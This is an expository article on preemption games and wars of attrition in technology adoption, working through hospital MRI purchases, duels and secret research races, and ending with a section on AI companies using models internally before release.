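# Preemption and Wars of Attrition in the Deployment of Technology

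## What a timing game is

A timing game is a contest in which each player chooses when to act, and each player's result depends on when all of them act. Two hospitals that could each buy the first scanner in town are playing a timing game, as are two companies with rival AI models nearly ready for release. The idea comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists have used timing games since the early 1980s to explain why firms adopt new technology when they do.

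Most work on timing games starts from two families. In a preemption game, a player does better by acting before the rival than after, so the fear of being second leads both to act earlier. In a war of attrition, both players lose something by waiting, but the one who gives way second does better than the one who gives way first, so both hold out. (Preemption here is unrelated to the legal doctrine under which federal law overrides state law.) The study of preemption began with duels, in which two marksmen approach each other and each must decide when to fire. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) traces it to a conference held by the RAND Corporation in 1949. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study fights between animals over things such as fallen prey.

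### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. For a firm, it is usually profit, discounted so that a dollar next year counts for a little less than a dollar today.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. It is a prediction about players who understand the game and expect the others to understand it too. It is not a recommendation, and it can be bad for every player. A game can have more than one equilibrium.

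A player in a timing game may do best to be unpredictable, as a soccer player does by varying the direction of penalty kicks. The player's strategy is then a probability of moving at each date instead of a single date. In a war of attrition, this probability per unit of time is called the concession rate.

### Three payoffs for every date

Suppose there are two players, and each can move once and cannot take the move back. For any date *t* there are three ways in which the first move can happen, and each player has a payoff for each of them:

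- *L(t)*, the leader's payoff, if this player moves at *t* and the other has not yet moved;
- *F(t)*, the follower's payoff, if the other player moves first at *t*;
- *M(t)*, the payoff to each if both move at *t* together.

The follower may still act later, but these payoffs already include whatever it does next. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, explain that once one firm has entered a market, the other only has to choose its own best date given what has happened, so the leader's date determines the payoffs of both.

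Their example is two phone makers, like Apple and Samsung, each deciding when to launch a new phone. The first to launch may win loyal customers and sell them related products, while the second may have a better phone with more memory, perhaps at a lower cost. The table gives made-up profits for two such firms.

| Date of the first launch | Launching first, *L* | Launching second, *F* | Launching together, *M* |
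|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| April | 24 | 32 | 15 |
| July | 42 | 30 | 20 |
| October | 60 | 25 | 22 |

October is the best date to be first, but a firm that expects its rival to launch then can earn 42 by launching in July instead of 25 by following. Both firms can work this out, so the first launch moves up to July. It moves no earlier because in April a firm earns more by following (32) than by leading (24). From July on this is a preemption game, because *L* is greater than *F* and each firm hurries to avoid following.

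Two housemates who each wait for the other to take out an overflowing trash can are in a war of attrition. Taking it out is unpleasant, but the kitchen gets worse for both of them every day it stays. Whoever gives way does the work, and the other gets a clean kitchen without doing any. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) states the exact conditions. The payoff from following, *F*, must be greater than the payoff from leading, *L*, and also greater than the payoff from moving at the same time. *L* must also fall as time passes, so that a player who is going to give way first would rather do it sooner. If *L* did not fall, players would lose nothing by waiting, and there would be no war of attrition.

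### First movers and second movers

The gain from acting before a rival is a first-mover advantage. The gain from acting after a rival, often by learning from the rival's move, is a second-mover advantage. Which advantage a market offers is an empirical question, and the answer has changed as studies have improved. Hoppe's (2002) survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes a study of 50 markets by Golder and Tellis that included failed pioneers, which earlier studies had left out. Almost half of the pioneers did not survive, and later entrants were more successful on average.

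Uncertainty about a technology can help determine whether firms race to adopt it or wait for a rival to go first. In a model by Hoppe, a new technology raises profits with probability *p* and otherwise leaves them unchanged, and everyone learns which when the first firm adopts. If *p* is high enough, the firms race. Below a certain level of *p*, the second mover does better because it can let its rival pay to test the technology, then adopt only if the test succeeds. Near that level, a small drop in *p* can leave both firms better off by ending the race and the losses it caused.

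Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube studied products whose quality rises until launch. They found that when improvement takes mainly time, firms race to launch first. When it takes mainly spending on research, the second mover has the advantage and the first launch comes later.

### A contest that changes family

In the phone makers' table, *F* is greater than *L* in January and April, because the phones are so immature that each firm would rather the other went first. Neither launches, but this is not yet a war of attrition, because the payoff from leading is still rising and waiting costs nothing. It would be one if the firms were losing money while they waited. Between April and July, *L* rises above *F* and the race begins.

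A label such as "preemption game" may fit only part of a contest. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, distinguishes *local* first-mover advantages from local second-mover advantages. Players may give way at some rate over time when there is a local second-mover advantage, whereas the contest typically ends abruptly when there is a local first-mover advantage.

*Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) illustrates both preemption and the war of attrition with two coffee shops in a town. They run the same franchise, and price competition leaves neither with any profit. Either can pay for a refit and switch to a different franchise. If one switches, each has its own market, but only the shop that switched has paid for a refit. So each would like the other to switch, which can lead to a war of attrition. But if the new franchise becomes profitable enough,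 each shop would rather be the one that switches, and they race to switch first.

Profits in this model rise and fall at random, and the shops can be in one of three situations. Nothing happens, or they are in a standoff, where each holds out with some chance of giving way at any moment, or they are in a race, where at least one switches at once. If profits were predictable, one shop would always give way before the race could start, but because they are random, there is always some chance that neither does. In a simulation that began with neither shop wanting to move, many runs reached the race through the standoff.

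Larger groups can show the same turn from waiting to rushing. Park and Smith imagine a radio station that gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller. Waiting takes up each listener's time, but calling early is pointless, so at first most listeners wait and only a few calls trickle in. Later a rush of calls jams the lines. The rush starts earlier than one might expect, because a listener who calls just before the crowd does not have to share the chance of winning with it. Other contests mix the motives to wait and to rush without dividing into clear phases. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) models a contest in which the player who stays behind collects a higher income after the rival has moved, but takes a one-time loss for being last.

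### What the contest itself costs

Economists call the profit from an opportunity a rent. Rent dissipation is the loss of a technology's rent through the contest to obtain it.

*Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) describes the simplest illustration, the grab-the-dollar game. A dollar lies between two players, and at each turn either can grab it. A player who grabs alone gets the dollar, but if both grab, each loses a dollar. In the equilibrium where the players behave alike, each grabs with probability one half at every turn and has an expected gain of zero. The expected losses from grabbing together cancel the expected gains from grabbing alone, because the players have no way to settle who goes first. Nothing is lost in the other equilibria, in which one player always grabs and the other never does.

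In a race to adopt a technology, the loss comes from bad timing. Smirnov and Wait describe firms entering much earlier than a firm without rivals would. The two phone makers earn a combined 72 if one launches in July, 85 if one launches in October, and only 40 if both launch in July. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole showed that with two firms the threat of preemption gives the leader and the follower the same payoff, a result known as rent equalization. In a war of attrition, the loss comes from holding out, and in Park and Smith's model it uses up the entire difference in payoff between the best and worst places in the order.

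These are losses to the players, not necessarily to everyone. A firm without rivals does not usually collect the whole benefit of an innovation, so its best release date may not be the best one for its customers, and some hurrying may benefit them. If firms release the product before it is safe, customers lose too.

### Moves that the rival can see, and moves that it cannot

The phone makers, like the two housemates, know at once when the other has moved. Game theorists call this a noisy game, after the duelist who hears the other's shot. In a silent game, nobody sees the rival's move, so each player must in effect choose a date at the start and stick to it. The radio listeners are in a silent game because none of them can tell how many others have already called. Park and Smith also give entry into high-technology markets and film release dates as examples, where firms decide long before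 the public sees anything.

Whether firms can see each other's moves can change whether the early mover earns more. Hoppe compares two treatments of the same problem, when to adopt a cost-cutting technology that becomes cheaper to install each year. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 version, each firm commits to a date in advance and cannot react to the other. One firm adopts early, the other late, and the early one earns more. In Fudenberg and Tirole's version, the firms can watch each other and respond instantly. The early adopter's advantage cannot last, because if one firm planned to adopt at the best date, the other would adopt slightly earlier, the first would then move earlier still, and so on.

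### Two better-known games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. A preemption game can also leave both players worse off than they could have been, but each player's best date depends on the rival's date, and each is tempted to go only a little sooner. A promise by one player also has a different effect in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is held to a promise to cooperate gets the worst result, while the other defects and gets the best. In a preemption game, Hoppe points out, both firms may do better if just one of them can credibly promise not to go first, since the other then has no reason to rush.

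Chicken is closer to the war of attrition. Two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and they crash if neither does. In the standard version, each driver again makes a single choice, and the danger comes all at once. A war of attrition need not involve a crash. Losses build day by day, and each player can reconsider daily whether to continue. Past losses are no reason to continue or to stop.

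Both games have several equilibria. In chicken, either driver may be the one to swerve. Hendricks and colleagues show that a war of attrition has, in any interesting application, an equilibrium in which one player gives way at the start, and that under some conditions it also has infinitely many in which both hold out for an uncertain time. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine whether a standoff will be long. That also depends on which equilibrium the players expect, for instance on whether each believes the other will yield.

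## Hospitals buying MRI scanners

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves to take pictures of the inside of the body, and is one of the most expensive machines a hospital can buy. American hospitals began installing scanners in the 1980s, and each had to decide when to buy. New machines usually get cheaper, so a hospital can save money by waiting, but a hospital that buys early can draw patients away from its rival while it has the only scanner in town.

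Fudenberg and Tirole built their 1985 model for decisions of this kind. The example below applies their method to invented numbers. Two identical hospitals serve a town, and their yearly profits depend on which of them own a scanner.

| Who owns a scanner | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Neither hospital | 5 each |
| One hospital | 11 for the owner, 3 for the other |
| Both hospitals | 6 each |

A scanner costs 100 at the start. Its price falls continuously at 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. Each hospital can buy one scanner, learns at once when the other buys, and can respond immediately.

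### Working backward from the last purchase

Once one hospital has bought a scanner, the race to buy first is over, and the other only has to decide when a scanner is worth the price. Buying would raise its profit from 3 to 6 a year, so waiting costs it 3 a year. Waiting also saves it 20% of the price a year, because it keeps earning 10% interest on its money while the price falls by 10%. It should buy when this saving has fallen to 3, which happens in year 19, when the price reaches 15. The date is the same whether its rival bought in year 2 or year 12.

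The same rule gives the best date for a hospital that wants to buy first and does not fear preemption. Buying would raise its profit from 5 to 11, so it should buy when 20% of the price equals 6. This happens in year 12, when the price is 30.

To find out whether a hospital can safely wait until year 12, we need the payoffs from leading and following at every date. Write *x* for e^(−0.1*t*), so that the price in year *t* is 100*x*. Because the interest rate is also 10%, *x* is also today's value of a dollar received in year *t*. A profit of 5 a year forever is worth 50 today, and each hospital's payoff differs from 50 as follows:

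- The leader, buying in year *t*, gains 6 a year until year 19 and 1 a year after that, and pays 100*x* for the scanner. Its payoff is *L* = 42.5 + 60*x* − 100*x*².
- The follower loses 2 a year from year *t* until year 19, gains 1 a year after that, and pays 15 in year 19. Its payoff is *F* = 52.25 − 20*x*.

The next table gives both payoffs for several dates, which are rounded.

| Year of the first purchase | Price | Leader's payoff, *L* | Follower's payoff, *F* |
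|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 24.59 | 35.88 |
| 4.3 | 65 | 39.25 | 39.25 |
| 8 | 45 | 49.27 | 43.26 |
| 12 | 30 | 51.50 | 46.25 |
| 16 | 20 | 50.54 | 48.21 |

### Why the first purchase comes in year 4.3

Suppose both hospitals expect the first purchase in year 8. The first buyer's payoff would be 49.27 and the second buyer's 43.26, so the hospital expecting to buy second would do better to buy just before year 8. The same is true of any date between year 4.3 and year 19, because the first buyer's payoff is higher than the second's. Before year 4.3 the second buyer's payoff is higher, so neither hospital wants to buy first. The first purchase therefore comes in year 4.3, at a price of 65, and the other hospital buys in year 19.

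Each hospital ends up with a payoff of 39.25. The payoffs are equal, which is called rent equalization, because if they differed, the worse-off hospital would have a reason to buy sooner. The hospitals are identical, so the model doesn't determine which one leads, and Hoppe notes that in the equilibrium each is the leader with probability one half. If both bought in year 4.3 by accident, each would get only 14.25.

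Each hospital would have 50 if nobody had invented the scanner. They end up with less because the scanner mostly moves patients from one hospital to the other. Their combined profit is 10 a year without a scanner, 14 with one and 12 with two, a small gain for machines that cost 65 and 15. These figures leave out the benefits to patients, who get the first scanner almost eight years sooner than they would if the leader could safely wait.

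### If the hospitals fixed their dates in advance

If the two hospitals had to commit to purchase dates at the start, as in Reinganum's model, one would buy in year 12 and end up with 51.50, and the other would buy in year 19 and end up with 46.25.

The hospital with 46.25 would like to be first, but buying earlier would not help. If it committed to buying just before year 12, its rival could not react and would still buy in year 12. The two would share the market almost from the start, and the hospital that moved first would get about 44. In Fudenberg and Tirole's version, the rival sees that it has lost the race and puts off its own purchase until year 19. The hospital that jumped ahead then has the only scanner for seven years, which makes jumping ahead worthwhile.

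So the race depends on each hospital being able to see the other's move and change its plans. Real hospitals are probably somewhere between the two models. They would almost certainly notice a rival's new scanner, but they cannot cancel their own orders without cost.

### Waiting together

If the gain from being the only owner is small enough, the hospitals can avoid a race to buy first. Suppose the sole owner earns 9 a year instead of 11, and everything else stays the same. If the hospitals buy together, they do best to wait until year 30, when the price is 5, and each gets 50.25. The most a hospital could get by buying first is 49.50, in year 16. Neither gains by going first, so waiting together until year 30 is an equilibrium.

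If a sole owner's profit is 11, the same plan fails because a hospital could get 51.50 by buying in year 12, more than the 50.25 it would get by waiting.

Even when waiting together is an equilibrium, racing is also an equilibrium. With a profit of 9, the first purchase in a race would come in year 8, and each hospital would be left with 43.25. If each hospital expects the other to rush, each does best to rush. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, points out that there is a range of equilibria with joint purchases, and that Fudenberg and Tirole gave several arguments for treating the best of them as the reasonable prediction. The hospitals would still have to trust each other to follow it.

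### More than two buyers

Fudenberg and Tirole showed that payoffs need not be equal when there are more than two firms. If there are three hospitals, the other two may either race to buy or wait together after the first one buys. The leader's payoff depends on which they do, so it can jump from one date to the next, and there may be no date at which leading and following give the same payoff.

Purchases can also come in clusters when the group is larger. Suppose three clinics earn nothing from scanning until they buy a machine, and face the same prices and interest rate as before. A sole owner earns 7 a year, two owners earn 5 each, and three owners earn 2 each. The last clinic buys in year 23, when the price is 10. Because each clinic wants to avoid being last, competition brings the second purchase forward to year 9.2, when the price is 40.

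A clinic would have to buy before year 9.2 to be the only owner for a while. But at a price of 40 or more, buying a year earlier costs at least 8, and a sole owner earns only 7. So two clinics buy at the same moment in year 9.2. Neither copies the other and they don't agree on a date, though an observer might think so. If a sole owner earned 9, one clinic would buy in year 6.9 and the two purchases would no longer coincide. Every clinic gets the same payoff of 1 in this example because a clinic without a machine loses nothing when others buy.

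### What happened with real scanners

A hospital may buy an MRI scanner early for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is business stealing, where the hospital counts the patients it takes from its rival as a gain, although the rival loses them. The other is fear of preemption.

In the worked example, a company that owned both hospitals would buy a single scanner in year 16, for a total payoff of 104. If separate owners fixed their purchase dates in advance, they would buy in years 12 and 19, and their combined payoff would fall to 97.75. This drop is due to business stealing, since neither hospital can preempt the other. When the hospitals can watch and respond to each other, the first purchase moves to year 4.3 and the total falls to 78.50, so preemption causes most of the loss.

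Philipp Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, found the opposite for American hospitals. He used data that followed hospitals over time, and from differences in their competition, local demand and purchase dates he estimated what a scanner cost and how much profit it brought under different conditions. He then used these estimates in a timing game to calculate what would have happened without some of the effects of competition.

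Competition substantially changed when hospitals adopted scanners and how much profit they made. Most of the change came from business stealing, in which a hospital with a scanner draws patients from other hospitals. Preemption, in which hospitals hurry to avoid being second, accounted for a small but statistically significant share.

This result depends on the model, because Schmidt-Dengler had to calculate what would happen if hospitals could steal patients but could not preempt each other, a case nobody had observed. If hospitals bought scanners for reasons outside the model, the estimates could wrongly attribute those purchases to competition. In *Hospital adoption of medical technology*, Teplensky, Pauly and colleagues (1995) tested whether hospitals bought MRI scanners for profit, to be technological leaders, or to provide excellent care. The way insurers paid may also have mattered.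 *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* found that hospitals were slower to install scanners between 1983 and 1993 in areas where the share of patients in health maintenance organizations, which are insurance plans that limit the care they pay for, grew more.

Studies of other industries give mixed support. Hoppe describes Genesove's work on American daily newspapers, which could switch to offset printing presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to switch. That fits preemption, but a newspaper without a rival also has no readers to steal, so the finding does not separate preemption from the motive of stealing readers. Karshenas and Stoneman found little evidence that competition affected British firms' purchases of computer-controlled machine tools. Firm size and expected prices mattered more.

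The clearest test of preemption comes from drive-in movie theaters, which spread across the United States between 1945 and 1957. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* argues that opening early to keep rivals out makes sense only in mid-sized markets, because rivals would stay out of small markets anyway and enter large ones regardless. If preemption mattered, the chance of an early opening should therefore not simply rise or fall with market size, and the paper found this pattern in the data.

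### A preemption race in the laboratory

An experiment can give people the same opportunity with and without rivals, which real markets rarely do. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea recruited 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for *Preemption Games* (2008), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010. Each student watched an on-screen line that showed the value of an investment. The line moved up and down at random but tended to rise, and the opportunity could vanish at any moment. A student who invested earned the current value minus a private cost, which the computer drew at random between 50 and 80.

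The students first played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, in which the first to invest took the profit and the other two got nothing. The researchers used two settings for how the value moved, and gave each to half of the students.

Students who played alone typically invested when the value reached about 80 in one setting and about 87 in the other. In groups of three, they invested at about 66 or 67 in both. As the theory predicted, the setting clearly affected students who played alone but had no detectable effect on those with rivals, because a player who expects to lose the opportunity has little reason to consider how its value might grow.

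The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the rounds, and the student with the highest cost won less than 5%. When the student with the second-lowest cost won, the two lowest costs were usually close. So at least the student who stood to gain the most from the investment usually won.

The theory was less accurate about the details. It predicts that players with higher costs should settle for smaller profits, but many students seemed to aim for about the same profit whatever their cost. In the researchers' simulations, that simple rule earned less than a cent per round below the best strategy. The students also hurried more in later rounds, accepting smaller profits. Those who played alone mostly invested earlier than was optimal in theory, so some of the haste was not a response to rivals.

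The experiment differs from the hospitals' problem in two ways. The losers got nothing, whereas a hospital that buys second still gets a useful scanner. The students learned only after the round whether and when their rivals had invested, so they could not react to one another. The results are good evidence that people give up much of an investment's value when they fear losing it, but the experiment did not test whether a leader and a follower end up with equal payoffs.

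### Why the profits might survive

The small share that Schmidt-Dengler attributes to preemption suggests that the pressure to buy early can be weaker than in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Economists have proposed several explanations, each changing one of the model's assumptions.

One possibility is that the product improves while firms wait. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can each launch a product once, with a quality that rises steadily until launch. The firm that launches first has the market to itself until the other brings out a better version. If the better version earns enough, the follower gets a higher payoff than the leader, so neither firm wants to preempt the other. One firm then launches on the date it would have chosen without the threat of preemption, and it loses no profit to the contest. The leader would prefer to be the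 follower, but it cannot make its rival go first, and waiting longer would lower its own payoff.

In their example, this outcome requires customers to differ enough in what they will pay for quality that a basic and an advanced version can sell side by side without a price war. The race returns if the first product locks customers in. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube reworked this example and found that the follower has the advantage only when improvement takes heavy spending on research. A hospital waiting for a better scanner does not pay directly for the manufacturer's research, which makes the race more likely.

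A hospital may also be unsure whether its rival could buy first. Hendricks supposes that some firms are innovators, who can be the first to install a technology, and others are imitators, who can only copy. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. In the original model, a hospital buys in year 4.3 because it is certain that its rival would otherwise buy a moment later. If it is unsure and neither hospital buys in year 4.3, it may conclude that its rival is an imitator and that it can safely wait until year 12. An innovator therefore gains by holding back so that its rival takes it for an imitator.

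In equilibrium, neither firm moves for a while. After that, each innovator may move at any moment, and is certain to move by the date it would choose if it didn't fear preemption. With the hospitals' numbers and a 10% chance that the rival is an imitator, nobody buys before year 5. A hospital that can go first expects 42.0 instead of 39.25, a modest gain that shrinks to zero as the doubt about the rival disappears. Hendricks shows that the initial wait can be much longer when the cost of the technology falls quickly. In that case, unlike in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the first firm to adopt earns more than the second.

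Hendricks supports this idea with an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to claim the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. If both players reason perfectly, the first player claims at once. That happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results made sense if players believed there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would keep passing.

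Hospitals also buy more than one scanner over the years, while most of these models allow each firm a single purchase. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* analyzes two firms that can expand repeatedly in a market that grows at random. If demand is volatile enough, or grows fast enough compared with the interest rate, both firms invest together at the best date for society. Otherwise the timing is worse, but under a wide range of realistic conditions the firms still do not compete away their profits. In a model by Riordan and Salant, which Hoppe describes, firms can also upgrade repeatedly as technology improves, but if they compete on price, the threat of preemption leads one firm to make every upgrade.

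## Duels, and technology used in secret

Each of the two hospitals learned immediately when the other bought a scanner, but a company that uses a new technology only in its own offices can hide it for months. Secrecy can make rivals hurry or take their time, depending on the details. Duels are a good place to start because they have exact solutions.

Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to advise the US Air Force, studied duels around 1950. Two duelists walk toward each other, each with one bullet. The chance *t* that a shot hits rises from 0 at the start to 1 when they meet, so *t* can also measure time. A duelist scores 1 for hitting the other and −1 for taking a hit. If neither hits, both score 0.

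### Shots that both can hear

Suppose each duelist can hear the other fire. If the first shot misses, the other duelist knows he is safe and keeps walking until he cannot miss. A duelist who fires first at *t* therefore wins with probability *t* and loses with probability 1 − *t*, so the leader's payoff is *L* = 2*t* − 1 and the follower's is *F* = 1 − 2*t*.

At 0.4, the leader expects −0.2 and the follower 0.2, so each would rather wait. At 0.6, the leader expects 0.2 and the follower −0.2. Both duelists fire at 1/2, where the payoffs are equal, for the same reason the first hospital bought in year 4.3.

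If one duelist is a better shot, both still fire at the same moment, when their chances of hitting add up to 1. If the weaker duelist's chance is always half the stronger one's, they fire when the chances are 1/3 and 2/3. The weaker duelist would like to get closer before shooting, but the stronger one would then fire first with an even better chance.

### Shots that nobody hears

If the pistols are silent, neither duelist can tell whether the other has fired and missed, and planning to fire at 1/2 no longer works. The other duelist could fire just before 1/2 and win half the time. After a miss, that duelist would be hit only half the time, for an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Firing just before the opponent has a positive expected score against any fixed time, so each duelist must be unpredictable.

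In equilibrium, each player picks a date at random between 1/3 and 1, with probability density 1/(4*t*³). The density is 6.75 at 1/3 and 0.25 at 1, so early dates are much more likely than late ones.

To check that this is an equilibrium, we need the payoff from firing at a date *s* against a rival who chooses this way:

- If the rival's date *t* is later than *s*, the payoff is *s* − (1 − *s*)*t*, which equals *s* − *t* + *st*.
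- If the rival's date *t* is earlier than *s*, the payoff is (1 − *t*)*s* − *t*, which equals *s* − *t* − *st*.

The rival's average date is 1/2, so the *s* − *t* part averages *s* − 1/2. To average the *st* part, we integrate 1/(4*t*²), the product of *t* and the density. The integral is 1/(4*s*) − 1/4 over the dates after *s* and 3/4 − 1/(4*s*) over the dates before *s*. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by *s* gives 1/2 − *s*. The total is (*s* − 1/2) + (1/2 − *s*) = 0.

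Every date from 1/3 to 1 therefore has the same payoff. Firing before 1/3 is worse, because the payoff is then (3*s* − 1)/2, which is negative. Neither duelist can therefore gain by abandoning the random choice.

The chance that a duelist has fired by date *s* is (9 − 1/*s*²)/8. At 1/2 this is 5/8, so 62.5% of silent shots come before the date at which both duelists would fire if they could hear each other's shots. The average date is still 1/2, because the later shots are fewer but tend to be further from 1/2. The first shot comes on average at 5/12 (about 0.42), and in 86% of duels at least one duelist has fired before 1/2.

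### Why hearing slows duelists and speeds up hospitals

In a duel, the first shot comes earlier when neither player can hear the other fire. The hospitals' first purchase instead came later when neither could react to the other, in year 12 compared with year 4.3 when both could.

Open moves speed up a race when the news makes the follower back off, and slow it down when the follower can use the news against the leader. If a hospital sees its rival buy, it backs off, which makes buying early more attractive. A duelist who hears a miss waits and then wins for certain, so an early shot is riskier when the opponent can hear it.

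A duelist also has an advantage if he can hear his opponent's shot but his opponent can't hear his. If only one duelist has a silent pistol, neither fires before about 0.45, and the one with the silent pistol is about 10 percentage points more likely to win than to lose.

### Where technology differs from a duel

A duel is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the duelists' combined payoff is the same whenever they fire. Two firms that rush to adopt a technology, however, can both end up poorer, as the hospitals did.

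Firms also usually learn of a rival's move after a limited delay. Hoppe points out that fixing dates in advance is equivalent to making that delay infinite.

A duelist can see that there is an opponent, but a firm may not know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models two potential competitors who each enter the game at a random, secret time. Neither player knows whether the other has entered until one of them moves, which ends the game. This uncertainty tends to let the players keep more of the profit, much as Hendricks found when hospitals were unsure whether a rival could buy first. In this model, the pressure to move can fall as well as rise over time.

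### Progress that a rival cannot see

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms that know they are rivals but cannot see each other's progress. While a firm pays for research, its invention improves in random steps, which it keeps secret. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. The firm that patents gets the value of its own invention, and the other gets less than it would have by patenting first.

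Each firm knows only that its rival has not patented yet. In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate, a firm patents once its invention is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time. At the start, the rival has probably made little progress, so waiting carries little risk and the threshold is high. Later, the rival is probably close to patenting, so a firm will settle for a less valuable invention. In the long run, the threshold approaches the level that would be optimal if the rival were certain to patent after its next improvement.

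Suppose, as a simplified example, that improvements arrive once a year on average and add an average of 1 to the invention's value. The interest rate is 10%, research is free, and the losing firm gets nothing. A firm without a rival would wait to deploy its invention until it was worth 10. If the firm has a rival whose progress is secret, its threshold also starts at almost exactly 10, but eventually falls to 0.91.

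If both firms could see each other's progress, the race would be over by the time the combined value of the two inventions reached 1.82, which takes less than a year and a half on average. Each firm would see the other approaching the point at which it would patent, and the usual spiral would begin, with each trying to move just before the other. Secrecy keeps this from starting at once because neither firm knows how close the other is to patenting.

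The result is that a public race is shorter than a secret one, even if the firms play the public race's longest equilibrium. Under private information, the firms still patent too early to maximize their combined profit, at least when a rival's progress doesn't affect the value of coming second. Secrecy therefore brings them closer to the timing they would choose as a team, but the public waits longer to learn about the invention.

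Stronger patents can make firms wait longer to patent. They raise the value of the invention a firm already has, but also the value of the improvements it might still make. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that when research is costly enough relative to developing the invention, the second effect is larger and firms delay patenting.

### Bad news that a rival keeps to itself

Firms in that model can only make progress. In practice a firm may also discover that a project is a dead end, and its rivals may carry on if it says nothing. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) model this case in *Information disclosure in preemption races*. Several firms consider the same project, which is either good or bad for all of them. The first firm to invest pays a cost and earns 1 if the project is good. The others get nothing. Before investing, each firm runs its own tests, which a good project always passes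 and a bad one eventually fails. A failure may become public or stay secret.

When firms can keep failures secret, a firm that sees no rival investing cannot tell whether its rivals are still testing or have given up. Being the first to invest is then partly a bad sign about the technology, an effect known as the winner's curse, and firms respond by testing longer.

In one illustration, two firms can invest in a project that has an even chance of being good, and investing costs 0.7. A firm therefore needs to be 70% sure before it invests. Suppose a bad project fails a firm's tests at a rate of 0.8 a year. If every failure becomes public, the firms in effect share their tests, so both are 70% sure after a little over six months and try to invest then. If every failure stays secret, neither invests for almost thirteen months, and after that each picks its date at random.

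This delay doesn't help the firms. Their expected profit is zero whether or not failures are public, because each will jump ahead as long as any profit is left. If the project is bad, the chance that one of them invests in it is also the same in both cases, at 43%. Sharing bad news makes the firms learn faster, but they compete away the gain by investing sooner. If they could agree on a date, more disclosure would raise their joint profit.

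A regulator might therefore prefer secrecy. In this example, it would if the harm from investing in a bad project is more than 7/3 times the benefit from investing in a good one, because secrecy at least postpones the harm. If the ratio is smaller, the regulator would prefer disclosure because good projects would start sooner.

Secrecy does affect profits if one firm is more secretive than the other. Suppose one firm always reveals its failures and the other never does. The secretive firm learns from both firms' tests, so it can be more confident than its rival when it invests. Its expected profit is about 0.086, and the open firm's is zero. As with the silent pistol, the advantage comes from learning about the rival without revealing anything in return.

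Bobtcheff and colleagues find that total profit is highest when the two firms differ most. A rule that makes both disclose more by the same amount can therefore lower the total. This happens when coming second earns little, because the rule weakens the secretive firm's advantage. The rule raises the total when the second firm keeps a large enough share of the market. They conclude that a regulator should reduce the advantage of coming first before pushing for transparency.

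Some evidence suggests that firms learn from rivals' failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger of drug companies, which have to report their clinical trial results to regulators. When a rival dropped a drug, companies with a project based on similar technology became more likely to drop theirs, even though they had one fewer competitor. But openness may affect timing differently when the news is good. In a model by Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, where firms learn from successes, public news can lead to longer testing.

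### AI models in use before their release

Before an AI company sells access to a new model, its staff can use it for programming and research while rivals know little about it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, draw on work by Korinek and Vipra to argue that a company with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on its next version. A company can therefore benefit from using an AI model in secret before releasing it, whereas in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model a firm earns nothing from hidden progress until it patents.

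Companies have sometimes disclosed how far their internal models were ahead of their released ones. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, is an example from 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The difference may be much more than four hours, because METR considers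 its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", on May 8, between five and ten weeks after the test.

Later in May METR published a pilot assessment, covering February and March, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites it for the gap between companies' public capabilities and their internal ones, which are often private.

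The evidence is limited. A company decides which of its unreleased models to talk about, and is more likely to mention an impressive one. Outside testers can measure an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. The examples show that the gap can last for weeks or months, but not how large it usually is.

### Whether hidden models hurry rivals

Hopenhayn and Squintani's result suggests that secrecy should reduce the pressure to release early, because a company cannot see when a competitor is about to release a better model. This effect weakens over time, because the longer a competitor stays quiet, the more likely it is to be nearly ready. An announcement like OpenAI's in 2025 may end the effect sooner by showing rivals how far the company has got.

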